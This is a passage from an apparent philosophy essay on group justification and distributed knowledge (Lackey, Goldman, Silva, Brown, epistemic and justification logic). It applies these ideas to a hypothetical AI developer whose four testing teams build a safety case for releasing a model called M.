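- a reliable process of criticism monitors the research, and she can find out its results, or at least whether anyone found a defeater
- she contributes significantly to that criticism

Physicists at CERN come close to this. Different groups cross-check each other's work, nested panels review it, and two separate experiments, ATLAS and CMS, can test each other's findings, so no single physicist has to examine everything. M's integrator would find these conditions easier to meet than the recovery test, but harder than stating grounds for trust, because the integrator has to take part in the criticism.

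Uygun Tunç defines a reliable process as one whose contributions already "cohere into a unified body of scientific evidence". Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla doubt that anyone can establish this. If the teams' standards clash badly enough, the process is not reliable and nobody knows the result, however diligent each member was. Tunç's account therefore explains how an individual could know a joint result in a well-run collaboration, but it cannot show that a given collaboration is well run. It does suggest that critics need to examine the teams' thresholds as well as their experiments, because they could otherwise miss the clash.

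Uygun Tunç also considers methods whose reliability nobody can yet assess. Researchers who use them may have good reasons to accept a conclusion provisionally, but they are not in a position to know it. Some AI evaluations probably rely on such methods, including the time-horizon measurements that METR itself called unstable for the strongest models.

### Four thresholds for model M

Suppose that each of M's teams sets its own threshold for a pass:

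| Team | Threshold | Result | Error the team most wants to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | M solves at most 30 of 100 attack tasks | 22 | A false alarm, because one delayed an earlier product |
| Safeguards | At most 5% of the red team's attempts succeed | 4% | A missed weakness, because users broke the last product |
| Threat modelling | At least 5 of 8 specialists judge the added risk small | 6 | Neither in particular |
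| Monitoring | The team catches at least 80% of planted misuse within a day | 83% | Accusing innocent users |

All four teams report a pass. But when the specialists judged what would follow if M's ability was limited, they pictured a model that solves about 10 of the 100 tasks, so their judgement does not cover a model that solves 22. The capability team set the threshold at 30 because it was tired of false alarms, and that preference has shaped the top claim without anyone deciding that it should.

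If there is no integrator, the four reports go straight to the executives. The work is divided, the teams' choices involve inductive risk, and their values differ, so three of the premises hold. Strictly speaking, the fourth does not, because the capability team works in the same building and anyone could ask it why it chose 30. But asking is nobody's job, and after a year or two of staff turnover the answer may be lost. Nobody can vouch for the case, though it would have been easy to make sure somebody could. This conclusion is weaker than Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla's, but the situation is nearly as bad for the people who rely on the release decision.

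An integrator who arrives after the testing can fix some of the problems. She can discover that "limited" meant 10 tasks to one team and up to 30 to another, and ask the specialists whether they would still call the risk small at 22. If the teams hand over scores as well as verdicts, she can also apply a different threshold. But she cannot undo the choices that went into the score, such as which 100 tasks to include and whether to count a task as solved if M needed a hint. To understand those choices, she depends on what the capability team wrote down or remembers.

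An integrator who starts before the testing is in a position more like Prony's. She can tell the capability team what the threat modellers mean by "limited", and set the threshold for each finding according to its role in the argument. The thresholds need not be equally strict, just as an emergency room and a court should tolerate different errors. If monitoring is only a backup, a looser standard for it may be reasonable, provided she says so. The case still contains value judgements, but she makes the largest ones herself, openly, and can answer for them.

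However, central control lets one person's bias affect every threshold. The integrator works for the developer and may want the release to go ahead as much as anyone. Four teams with different worries might at least err in different directions. It would be sensible for someone without a stake in the release to review the thresholds before testing starts.

Even an early integrator may be unable to recover the reasons for some choices. Suppose the capability team took 60 of its 100 tasks from an old public benchmark, whose makers disbanded without recording why they left out certain kinds of attack. Kukla's premise then holds for those 60 tasks, as it does for old code in a climate model. The integrator could replace those tasks, or have someone compare them with recent real attacks and report what is missing. If there is no time for either, she can still vouch for the rest of the case, but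 the record should state that nobody knows the reasons behind that part of the test.

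## Can a group be justified when its members have different reasons?

Even if nobody can personally vouch for the whole case for M, the developer might still be justified as a group in accepting it. People already talk about organisations this way, as when they ask what a company knew about its product. Since the 1990s, several philosophers have tried to explain what makes a group's belief justified. They disagree mostly about cases in which everybody reaches the same conclusion for different reasons.

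M's teams could easily end up like this. Suppose all four sign a statement accepting the top claim. The capability team signs because it considers M too weak to matter, since M solved only 22 of the team's 100 attack tasks. The threat modellers have not seen that result. They watched an earlier model of similar size help professional hackers and believe M will be at least as good. They sign only because they trust the safeguards to stop nearly all misuse. The safeguards and monitoring teams sign because of their own results and have no view on how capable M is.

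Each team's belief is reasonable given what it has seen, though two of M's teams contradict each other about a fact. METR and Anthropic also agreed for different reasons, but they differed mainly over how much weight to give each one.

### Justification by agreement

On a joint acceptance account, a group's reasons are whatever its members agree to treat as the group's reasons. *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification* (Schwengerer, 2023) describes two versions. Frederick Schmitt (1994) holds that a group justifiably believes a claim if it has a good reason for the claim and believes it for that reason. The group has a reason only if all its members would openly express willingness to accept it together as the group's reason. Raul Hakli (2011) holds that the group must be able to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, using reasons that its members can collectively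 accept. The group shares its standards of evidence with a wider community, and that community decides which challenges are reasonable and what counts as a successful defence.

These accounts work best for juries. In *When Do Groups Know* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Jennifer Lackey describes a murder trial in which every juror has heard, from reliable hearsay, that the defendant ran from the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has ruled this evidence inadmissible. On the admissible evidence alone, the jury justifiably believes that the defendant is innocent, but no individual juror does, because each knows about the blood. Joint acceptance explains the difference, since the jurors accepted only the admissible evidence as the jury's reasons. Carter, in *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, adds a committee of three experts who use a standard laboratory method to date a pot to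 about 14,000 BC, though all three are creationists who privately believe the earth is less than 6,000 years old.

Lackey replies that the jury's justification is legal and not epistemic, because satisfying the rules of the court does not make a belief about what happened reasonable. Simion (2022), in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups'*, disagrees. A jury's main task is to weigh evidence, so she thinks the rule against hearsay is an epistemic rule and part of what makes a dozen people a jury. On her view, the jury is therefore justified even though the jurors are not. This is plausible for juries, because the rule comes from outside and applies to every trial. It would be a poor defence for M's developer, which largely decides what evidence goes into its safety case.

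Lackey's main objection is that joint acceptance lets a group become justified at will. She imagines that every operative member of the tobacco company Philip Morris, meaning everyone with a part in deciding what the company thinks, knows that smoking causes lung cancer and privately believes that this gives the company a reason to put warning labels on its packets. Because money is at stake, none of them will accept it as the company's reason, so on Schmitt's account the company does not have that reason. In a second version, they agree to accept that the scientists are all liars, which gives the company a reason to dismiss the research. If its remaining evidence is a few small studies in which nobody happened to develop cancer, the company could be justified in believing that smoking is harmless, which Lackey considers absurd.

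Carter has a related worry. Ordinary believers lose justification for a belief when they learn, or ought to have learned, something that counts against it. It is hard to see how a group could lose justification this way if it believes only what its members have committed themselves to accepting.

Schwengerer tries to save joint acceptance by putting a ceiling on it. Agreement among the members still creates a degree of justification, provided that the group's general way of forming beliefs is reliable. But the group can have no more justification than it would have with the evidence it *should* have. If *d'* is the degree that the members' agreement creates and *d\** is the degree that the proper evidence would support, the final degree is

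*d* = min(*d'*, *d\**).

So a group with a *d'* of 0.8 and a *d\** of 0.6 ends up at 0.6. A group should have any evidence that is both relevant to its role in society and easily available to it. A tobacco company's role includes knowing whether its product is safe, and the safety studies are easily available to it because its own members have read them. Each member's knowledge is weighted by their responsibilities. For example, a company's finance officer might have a weight of 0.75 on financial matters and five colleagues 0.05 each. If the officer and one colleague know the same figures, their weights total 0.80, and the company should have those figures too.

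This "anchored" account handles both tobacco cases because Philip Morris's *d\** is very low. Schwengerer admits that, on this view, the company still has no reason to print warnings, though it should have one and we can blame it for not having one. He also concedes that defenders of joint acceptance may see the account as a pyrrhic victory, since it borrows heavily from Lackey's theory.

On Schmitt's account, M's developer is not justified, because the teams signed a conclusion without agreeing on a reason. It could become justified after one meeting if all four teams accepted "the safeguards are strong" as the official reason and that reason was good, even though the capability team's own belief rests on something else. But the teams could also settle on "M is weak" if the threat modellers gave way to keep the release on schedule. The developer's evidence would then no longer include what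 the threat modellers saw. Hakli's account is harder to satisfy, because other experts would surely consider "How capable is M?" a reasonable challenge, and two of the developer's teams would give opposite answers.

Schwengerer's ceiling should prevent the convenient agreement, because we expect a company that releases a model to know what it can do. However, he says that evidence is not available to a group if it still conflicts after full discussion and neither side has a majority. If the capability team and the threat modellers remained deadlocked, neither side's evidence would count towards the ceiling, and the developer could avoid a lower grade because its experts disagree. That seems wrong for a safety case, where unresolved disagreement between experts is a reason for caution.

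### Counting the members who are justified

Alvin Goldman's social process reliabilism (2014) bases a group's justification on its members' own justification rather than on what they agree to say. Process reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For a group, the process turns members' beliefs into a group belief, for example by majority vote. Goldman requires this process to be conditionally reliable, meaning roughly that it usually gives true results when its inputs are true. The group's belief then becomes more justified as the share of members who justifiably hold it grows, and as the share who justifiably reject it shrinks.

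This account separates how many people hold a belief from how many have good grounds for it. Suppose nine out of ten engineers believe a bridge is sound, but four of the nine believe it only because the contractor is a friend. Only five of the engineers are then justified in the belief. Philip Morris could not become justified by a vote on this account, because its members cannot choose what evidence they personally have.

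The belief of M's developer earns the highest grade of justification on Goldman's account, because all four teams justifiably believe the top claim and none rejects it. One team thinks M is weak and another thinks it is dangerous, but the grade depends only on each team's conclusion and whether that team is justified in believing it.

### The museum guards

Lackey changed Goldman's museum example to show what counting members' justified beliefs leaves out. *Group Belief for a Reason* (Brown 2022) gives a version close to Goldman's. Of 100 museum guards, 20 justifiably believe that a guard called Albert is planning a theft, 20 that Bernard is, and 20 that Cecil is. All 60 conclude that there will be an inside theft. Goldman and Lackey can both accept that the guards as a group justifiably believe this. The guards' reasons differ but could all be true, because Albert, Bernard and Cecil may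 each be planning a theft.

In Lackey's version, all 100 guards justifiably believe that one of the guards is planning to steal a famous painting. But guards 1 to 20 believe that only Albert is planning it, guards 21 to 40 that only Bernard is, and so on. Most of them must therefore be wrong about who is planning the theft.

Lackey draws out the consequences with a similar case in The Philosophers' Magazine, set in a prison. There are 99 guards and three prisoners who might be planning an escape: Alan, Bart and Chris. A third of the guards justifiably believe that only Alan is planning one, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. So for each prisoner, 66 of the 99 guards justifiably believe that he is *not* planning an escape. By majority, the group is justified in ruling out Alan, Bart and Chris, and it knows that there are no other candidates. It should conclude that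 nobody is planning an escape. But all 99 guards justifiably believe that somebody is, so the group is justified in believing that too. Lackey calls this the Group Justification Paradox. (Majority votes on linked claims can cause trouble even when everybody's reasons are respectable and compatible.)

A second museum case shows that consistent reasons are not enough either. All 100 guards justifiably believe that a man stole the painting, and their reasons fit together. But for each reason, some guard knows something that defeats it. For instance, some guards might rely on a deep voice in the corridor, while a colleague knows that the voice came from a radio. If the guards shared everything they knew, they would have no good reason left to think the thief was a man.

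Lackey builds both lessons into her own account, which she published in 2016 and included in her book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). A group justifiably believes a claim if and only if:

- **Consistent bases.** A significant percentage of its operative members justifiably believe the claim, and the bases of their beliefs form a coherent set when added together.
- **Full disclosure.** If the members shared all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties require, no further evidence would emerge that left the claim insufficiently probable.

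Her account most naturally implies that M's developer is not justified. All four teams justifiably believe the top claim, but their combined bases include both "M is weak" and "M is a capable attacker". The wording could still allow the developer to be justified, because only a significant percentage of the operative members need to have bases that fit together. If three of the four teams are enough, the developer can set aside the capability team's basis, and the other three are compatible. The prison guards can't do the same, because the largest group of them with a consistent story is only a third.

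The developer would then have to meet the full-disclosure condition, and whether it does depends on how good the safeguards are. The red team's 4 per cent success rate hardly matters if M is weak, but it might matter a great deal if M can do what the threat modellers fear. The monitoring team may also know something the threat modellers do not, such as that 40 accounts got working attack code during its trial. It would then be in the same position as the guard who knows about the radio in the second museum case.

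The result also depends on whether the threat modellers *believe* that M is capable or only assumed it as a worst case. If they only assumed it, their claim is that the safeguards would be enough even if M were capable, which is consistent with M being weak. The developer would then have two compatible reasons for the top claim, and arguably a better case than either team could supply alone. An assumption and a belief can look the same in a report, so the integrator would have to ask the threat modellers which it was.

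### Objections to Lackey's conditions

Lackey goes further and argues that a group whose members have wildly conflicting bases has no belief at all. New evidence can count for the conclusion on one set of bases and against it on another, so the group cannot sensibly update. Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, replies with the example of an anti-vaccination group whose members all say that a vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Half think the company faked its data, and half think the disease is mild. The shared belief still explains what the group does and whom it expels, so Nagel would rather say that the group has an irrational belief. Nagel's description also seems better for M's developer, because the developer will act on the top claim by releasing M, and we would want to hold it responsible for doing so.

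But Lackey is right that conflicting bases cause trouble later. Suppose a customer asks for a version of M with fewer safeguards. The capability team would see no harm in this, while the threat modellers would be alarmed, so the four signatures wouldn't help the developer decide.

Dunn points out in a review of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* that compatible reasons can cause the same trouble. He imagines security advisers who all think a foreign country is at little risk of falling into chaos. Some mostly trust the economic indicators and others the political ones, and both look good. Their reasons are consistent, so Lackey would accept that the group has a belief. If the economy then collapses while politics stays calm, it is unclear whether the group's belief has been defeated, and the advisers would want different contingency plans. A group whose members have consistent reasons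 may therefore still not know what to do with new evidence.

Nagel also thinks Lackey's account may still be open to manipulation. Philip Morris could enlarge its board with people who know nothing about the harms of smoking, until the informed members were a tiny minority. The new members might justifiably believe that smoking is harmless, especially if the company gave them carefully selected studies. Lackey relies on individuals being unable to choose their evidence, but this doesn't prevent a company from choosing its board members. The full-disclosure condition might still rule out justification here, though Nagel doubts that deliberation would change the minds of people selected for their scepticism.

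It also matters a lot who counts as operative. Simion describes a country in which almost everyone believes in witches without evidence, while the king and his three ministers know that there are none. If the operative members are the government, Lackey's account implies that the people of this country justifiably believe that there are no witches, which sounds wrong. M's developer has a similar problem if only its executives are operative and they have all read the same two-page summary. Their beliefs would then have the same bases, so the contradiction between the teams would not violate the consistent-bases condition, and only the full-disclosure condition could reveal it.

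### The detectives

Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible*, keeps most of Lackey's verdicts but explains them differently. In his examples, three detectives are investigating the possible theft of a painting, and the three suspects are all called Hank. Each detective has different evidence, and all of it points to the first Hank. They don't have time to compare notes, so they tell each other only that their evidence strongly supports a theft. Silva thinks the team is justified in believing that somebody stole the painting, because their total evidence supports that conclusion and nothing in it counts against any detective's reasons.

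Silva agrees with Lackey that if each detective's evidence points to a different Hank, every detective is justified but the team is not. In a third version, the detectives stop after ten minutes, although they know they could easily find out more. Five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. All their evidence supports a theft, but they are not justified because they should have had more.

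Silva proposes that a group justifiably believes a claim on the basis of some evidence if and only if:

- **Sufficient evidence.** The evidence is a sufficient reason for the claim, and enough of the operative members do not have further evidence that would spoil it.
- **Responsibility.** Enough of the operative members have carried out the duties of enquiry that come with their roles, and the group properly bases its belief on the evidence.

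Unlike Lackey, Silva does not require any member to be justified. He imagines jurors who each privately conclude that a defendant is guilty by using tea leaves to interpret the evidence. In the jury room they ignore the tea leaves and reason properly from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints. Silva says that the jury is justified, although none of the jurors is. He also describes a board that studies complicated evidence and rightly reaches a conclusion. Days later, without the charts in front of them, all the members privately begin to doubt it, but each acts as if it were true because they assume the others still believe it. On his view, the board remains justified because of its earlier work. By the same reasoning, M's developer could remain justified after the whole capability team had left, even if nobody still employed there could explain the tests.

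Silva also thinks that Lackey's full-disclosure condition is too strict. She asks what *would* happen if the members discussed their evidence. Suppose there is a brilliant argument against the group's conclusion that the members would be very unlikely to think of. If there is even a slight chance they would find it, it is not strictly true that discussion would turn up nothing, so the group fails her condition. Silva asks only whether members did their duty, and they have no duty to think of brilliant arguments.

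His treatment of the conflicting detectives is less convincing. He argues that because the evidence doesn't support the guilt of any particular Hank, it doesn't support the claim that there was a theft. But evidence can support "one of these three did it" without supporting the guilt of any one of them. If three witnesses to a hit-and-run name three different drivers, we can still be confident that somebody hit the cyclist. The conflict undermines the shared conclusion only if it suggests that the evidence is unreliable in general, as it might if the painting could have been moved rather than stolen.

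This matters for M because the two teams' disagreement need not affect the top claim. If the safeguards are good enough even for a capable M, the top claim holds whichever team is right about M's ability. On Silva's account, the developer would still not be justified today, because the threat modellers have not read the capability report, and reading it is surely one of their duties. Once they had read it and done whatever else their role requires, the developer could be justified even if the two teams still disagreed. But if the safeguards are good enough only for a weak M, the total evidence does not support the top claim until somebody settles how capable M is.

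Silva's account is weakest when the members' evidence is adequate only in combination. Suppose each detective concludes from one flimsy clue that there was a theft, and the three clues together happen to be strong evidence. Silva leaves open the possibility that the team is justified, although every detective was rash and nobody put the clues together. He suggests that anyone who dislikes this result could add to each member's role a duty to have adequate evidence. A safety case needs at least that, and probably also an integrator whose duty is to check that the combined evidence is adequate.

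### What is the group's own reason?

Brown objects that Lackey's account doesn't identify the group's own reason for its belief. In the museum example, 20 of the 100 guards suspect Albert, 20 suspect Bernard and 20 suspect Cecil, so it would be arbitrary to choose one of these suspicions as the group's reason. If the suspicions were combined, the group would believe in an inside theft because Albert, Bernard and Cecil are all planning one, which no guard believes. And if the guards learned that Albert and Bernard were only planning a surprise party, the evidence against Cecil would still support an inside theft, but only 20 guards would still believe in one. A group that relied on all three suspicions would not give up its belief so easily.

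She makes the same point about 100 scientists, 60 of whom believe a result because of three different methods. Some of them may not understand the third method, so it is odd to say the whole team believes the result because of all three. The group's reason matters because it determines how well justified the belief is and which discoveries should overturn it.

Brown also questions whether everything a member knows belongs to the group's evidence, since members may keep things private or know things irrelevant to the group's business. She has suggested that a group might instead learn from its members as a hearer learns from a speaker. A hearer can be justified in trusting a reliable speaker even if the speaker has private grounds for doubt. On that model, four reliable reports could justify M's developer, and a doubt that no team had passed on would make no difference. This may be a fair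 description of how executives come to be justified, but it would give the teams a worrying incentive to keep their doubts to themselves.

Her own proposal is that a group's reason for believing something is whatever reason causes it to hold that belief. She describes a company whose members all believe, because of the evidence, that it is not polluting a river. The company itself believes this because a clean-up would be expensive. If the evidence had pointed the other way, the members would have changed their minds, but the company would not have.

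On this account, whether the developer is justified in accepting the top claim depends on why it accepted the claim, which the teams' signatures do not show. An integrator could start to find out by asking the executives which result from any of the four teams would have made them stop the release. If they cannot name one, the launch date is probably why the developer believes that M is safe, even though every team signed in good faith.

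## Does pooled knowledge amount to a justification?

Lackey's full-disclosure condition depends on what M's teams would find if they pooled everything they know. Logicians call this distributed knowledge and define it exactly. The definition can be used to show that the teams jointly have enough information to settle a question, even if none of them has settled it.

### Ruling out possible worlds

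Epistemic logic, the standard logic of knowledge, starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. People know a claim if it is true in every world that their information does not rule out. If someone has heard only that a die landed on an even number, three worlds remain open to her (2, 4 and 6). She knows that it did not land on 5, but not whether it landed on 6.

A group can rule out a world if any of its members can. If *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ are the sets of worlds that the members leave open, the group leaves open only their intersection, *W*₁ ∩ … ∩ *W*ₙ. A claim is distributed knowledge in the group if it is true in every world in that intersection.

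Suppose that after testing the bare model, M's capability team spent a few days trying it with a browser and the ability to run code. The team found that M could then take over a poorly defended server, and put this in an appendix because it expected the product only to answer questions. The safeguards team knows that the product includes both tools, but not what M can do with them. Call the product dangerous if M could take over a server from within it. There are four possible worlds:

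| World | M can take over a server if it has tools | The product gives M tools | The product is dangerous | Capability team | Safeguards team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Open |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Open | Ruled out |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Ruled out | Open |
| 4 | No | No | No | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Neither team knows that the product is dangerous, because the capability team cannot rule out world 2 and the safeguards team cannot rule out world 3. Only world 1 is consistent with what both teams know, so they have distributed knowledge that the product is dangerous.

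The safety case can easily miss a danger that shows only when the teams' knowledge is combined. The capability team's summary states that M's ability is limited, which is true of the bare model, and the safeguards team's summary states that the safeguards stop most misuse. If the integrator asks each team whether it knows the product to be dangerous, both will truthfully answer no. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi 2024) quotes a textbook description of distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he knew everything each member knows. M's integrator is supposed to be that person, but she has read only the summaries.

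### What the teams could tell each other

Logicians disagree about whether distributed knowledge should include information that the members could not put into words. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, contrast the intersection definition with a stricter one, full communication, under which a claim is distributed knowledge only if it follows logically from sentences that individual members know. The tool-access example meets both definitions, because "if the product has tools, it is dangerous" and "the product has tools" together imply that the product is dangerous. Any claim that meets the stricter definition also meets the intersection definition, but not vice versa.

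Here is a case where the two definitions differ. Suppose that M exists in a blue version and a green version. The developer's reporting form has no field for versions, so teams can state only whether the product is dangerous and who knows what about that. The capability team knows that the product is dangerous if and only if it uses the blue version. The safeguards team recognises the blue version from its behaviour. Together, they rule out every world except the one where the product uses the blue version and is dangerous. But neither team knows whether the product is dangerous, and each already expects the other not to know, so neither can write anything useful on the form. The danger is therefore distributed knowledge under the intersection definition but not under the full communication definition.

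Galimullin and Kuijer do not choose between the definitions. Supporters of the intersection definition can reply that the members might share information in other ways, such as pointing at the worlds they consider possible or merging their databases. For a safety case, full communication seems the better guide, because the integrator has to write the argument down. If the teams know something that their shared vocabulary cannot express, she needs to extend the vocabulary. This could happen when experienced testers recognise a suspicious log but cannot explain how.

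The same paper defines 12 variants of distributed knowledge, which differ in how members share information, how much they share, whether they take turns, and whether one member or all of them must learn the claim. These reduce to five distinct notions. If each member contributes a single sentence, however long, it makes no difference whether they take turns or how many of them must learn the claim, because a member can state a conditional without waiting to hear from anyone else. For example, the capability team can write "if it has tools, it is dangerous" without knowing what is in the product. The remaining differences arise only when members share infinitely many sentences, which is not a practical concern for a release decision, or information that no sentence can express.

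In practice, the difficulty is more often the quantity of information. Baltag and Smets (2021), in *Learning What Others Know*, point out that expressing everything one party knows would usually take a huge formula, and that sometimes no formula can do it. They therefore model sharing as giving someone access to a database, after which that person knows everything its owner knew. By that standard, M's integrator would know about the danger as soon as the capability team gave her access to its folders, even though a real integrator might never open the appendix.

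### After the meeting

Distributed knowledge describes the situation before a group's members talk, so it can differ from what they would learn by talking. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows this difference. For example, the claim "the product is dangerous and the capability team does not know it" is true in world 1, the only world that the pair's combined information leaves open, so the pair has distributed knowledge of it. But the capability team could never come to know this claim, because it would then know that the product is dangerous, which would make the claim false.

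Ågotnes and Wáng introduce a separate operator, *R*, where *R*_G *p* means that claim *p* is true once the members of group *G* have shared all their information. One checks this by replacing each member's set of open worlds with the intersection of the group's sets, leaving everyone else's set unchanged, and seeing whether *p* is true in the new model. After M's two teams share their information, both leave open only world 1, so "the product is dangerous and the capability team knows it" is now true.

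The operator is meant for meetings that outsiders can observe but not hear, as when a group goes into a closed room. Suppose M's integrator stays outside. If she knows what each team was able to find out, she can work out that the two teams now know whether the product is dangerous, but she doesn't know herself whether it is.

If everyone shares everything, all their distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A series of smaller meetings may not achieve this. Suppose the capability team meets the threat modellers, who then meet the safeguards team. The threat modellers and the safeguards team now have all three teams' information, but the capability team still lacks what the safeguards team knew. A developer that relies on separate meetings would need to bring the early participants back.

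### What the notion leaves out

In the tool-access example, the pair has distributed knowledge of the danger even if nobody has put the two facts together. Epistemic logic idealises individuals in a similar way, because it counts them as knowing everything that follows from what they know. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so anyone would count as knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 300 years to prove.

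Crescenzi drops some of this idealisation and finds that the intersection can then give the wrong answer. The paper's main example has two people, Carol and Bob, and two possible states. In the first state, Bob knows which state it is. In the second, he doesn't, and he fails to infer the state from his own uncertainty. We could imagine that Bob hears an alarm whenever there is an attack but never infers from silence that there is none, while Carol understands the alarm but cannot hear it. When there is no attack, neither of them rules out either state, so the intersection contains both. But if Bob tells Carol that he doesn't know of any attack, she can infer that there is none and tell him.

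In some of Crescenzi's groups, one member can make every inference the others can make, so it is enough for everyone to report to that person. In groups with no such member, two people have to receive all the information, reason about it separately, and exchange their conclusions in a second round. Crescenzi's reasoners differ only in how well they reason about their own knowledge. A malware expert and a statistician differ far more, so sending every report to one integrator is probably not enough. The integrator may have to send draft conclusions back to the teams and ask what else follows.

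Distributed knowledge also contains no chain of reasons. The intersection in the tool-access example shows that worlds 2, 3 and 4 are ruled out, but not which test ruled out each one or whether a reader could check it. A justification that passes the recovery test has to include the steps that ruled them out.

The last limitation is that knowledge cannot conflict. People can know only what is true, so their knowledge never rules out the actual world, and the intersection of the worlds that the teams leave open always contains at least that one. Beliefs can be false, and a group's beliefs may together rule out every world. Suppose the capability team believes that M is weak and the threat modellers believe that it is not. Then no world is open to both teams. If the developer believes whatever is true in every world that both teams leave open, it believes everything, including that M is safe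 and that M is dangerous.

### When beliefs conflict

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, describe two ways out. Most approaches rank people or claims, so that some beliefs override others. Their own method removes the conflicting beliefs altogether, which keeps the group consistent. The cost is that the group may lack a belief that some of its members hold. M's developer would end up with no belief about M's ability, and anyone who read only the group's beliefs would not learn that two teams had disagreed about it. (Voting is another option, though majority verdicts on linked claims can contradict each other.)

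Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) keep conflicting beliefs in the group's base and measure the disagreement. Each person has a base of explicit beliefs, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. A belief's weight in the group's base is the sum of the members' weights for it. The strength of a group's belief is the greatest total weight one can remove from the base, no matter which beliefs are removed, with the group still able to infer it. The degree of disagreement is the smallest total weight one must remove to make the base consistent.

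Their example is a committee that decides whether to put a research project on a list of fundable projects. All four members accept, with weight *k*₀, that a project belongs on the list if and only if its idea is innovative and its consortium is of high scientific standard. Ann believes that the idea is innovative (*k*₁), and Cath believes that it is not (*k*₃). Bob believes that the consortium is of high standard (*k*₂), and John believes that it is not (*k*₄).

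To see how this works, set *k*₀ = 3, *k*₁ = 4, *k*₂ = 2, *k*₃ = 1 and *k*₄ = 3:

- Ann and Bob together believe that the project belongs on the list. They need both of their opinions and the shared rule, so removing Bob's opinion, with a weight of 2, is enough to break the inference. The strength is one less than this, min(2*k*₀, *k*₁, *k*₂) − 1 = 1.
- Cath and John believe that it does not belong there. Either of their opinions is enough on its own, so one would have to remove both. The strength is min(2*k*₀, *k*₃ + *k*₄) − 1 = 3.
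- All four together have a disagreement of min(*k*₁, *k*₃) + min(*k*₂, *k*₄) = 3. The cheapest way to make them consistent is to drop Cath's opinion and Bob's, which leaves an innovative idea, a weak consortium and a rejection.

John's and Cath's doubts add up even though they concern different requirements. The same applies to the top claim for M, which requires both limited ability and strong safeguards. The case for the claim is only as strong as its weaker part, and doubts about the two parts add up. An integrator who considered each team's doubts separately could easily underestimate the combined doubt.

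However, adding up weights assumes the members are independent and their opinions count equally, as Lorini and Rozplokhas acknowledge. If two of M's teams doubt the safeguards because of the same faulty test, the method counts the test twice. The method also doesn't specify where the weights come from, and M's teams might mean different things by a weight of 3.

*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) pools evidence instead of beliefs. On this account, people know a claim if they have true evidence for it that does not conflict with any of their other evidence. Suppose the capability team knows that M can write working attack code because it has seen M do so, while another team has run a botched test in which M appeared unable to. Once the teams pool their evidence, the two results conflict, and the pair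 no longer knows what the capability team knew on its own. In some cases, a group knows less than any of its members.

Critics see this as a flaw in the account. Baltag and colleagues defend it by arguing that people with fallible knowledge cannot tell which of their beliefs amount to knowledge, so the best they can do is share all their evidence, including the misleading parts. This seems right for safety cases. The capability team's finding was true, but the developer shouldn't rely on it until somebody finds out what went wrong in the other test. Lackey's guard who knows about the radio has a similar effect on the museum guards, although that guard's news is accurate.

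Sometimes nobody needs to settle the conflict. Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, consider a self-driving car, A, that is heading for an obstacle in its lane while car B comes up in the next lane. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its lidar (a laser sensor) indicates that B is slow. A sorts its evidence into maximal consistent sets, each as large as possible without a contradiction, and looks for a plan that works in all of them. If driving slowly is acceptable, A can stay in its lane until B has passed. If A has to change lanes, B's speed matters, so A must decide which sensor to trust. It can do this only because it has recorded which sensor produced each reading. M's integrator could treat the teams' disagreement about M's ability in the same way, and go back to the sources only if the top claim depends on which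 team is right.

### Reasons with names

Justification logic makes such records part of the logic itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) introduces it with an example. If you claim to know that Abraham Lincoln was tall and somebody asks how, you mention the books you have read and the photographs you have seen, not that he was tall in every situation compatible with your knowledge. Epistemic logic defines knowing a claim as its being true in all such situations, whereas justification logic requires a reason for it.

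The basic formula is *t*:*F*, which means that *t* is a justification for *F*. The main rule is called application:

*s*:(*F* → *G*) → (*t*:*F* → [*s*·*t*]:*G*)

If *s* justifies "if *F*, then *G*" and *t* justifies *F*, then the combination *s*·*t* justifies *G*. In the tool-access example, let *c* be the capability team's appendix and *g* the safeguards team's description of the product. The appendix *c* justifies "if the product has tools, it is dangerous", *g* justifies "the product has tools", and *c*·*g* justifies "the product is dangerous". From the name *c*·*g*, a reader can tell which two documents to get and how to combine them. If the developer later removes the tools, the reader can also tell that this argument for the danger no longer holds.

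Many versions of the logic have a second operation, sum. The combination *s* + *t* justifies everything that either *s* or *t* justifies. If the integrator simply puts the teams' reports in one binder, she has a sum. The binder justifies both premises about M's tools, but it does not follow that it justifies the conclusion, because somebody still has to apply one premise to the other. Sum is also awkward for safety cases because if *s* justifies a claim, then *s* + *t* justifies it too, whatever *t* is. The claim therefore stays justified even if someone adds a defeater to the binder. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2017) uses a basic system that has application but not sum.

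Artemov is mainly concerned with good and bad reasons for the same true claim. In an example from Bertrand Russell (1912), a man believes that the late prime minister's surname began with B because he thinks it was Balfour. It was actually Campbell-Bannerman, which Russell counted under B, so the belief is true but is not knowledge. Artemov also describes a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Ordinary epistemic logic can express that such a belief is true and justified without being knowledge, but not that a good reason was also available. Artemov therefore separates the justifications a person accepts from those that produce knowledge. M's developer could likewise have a sound argument for the top claim in its files but rely on a bad one.

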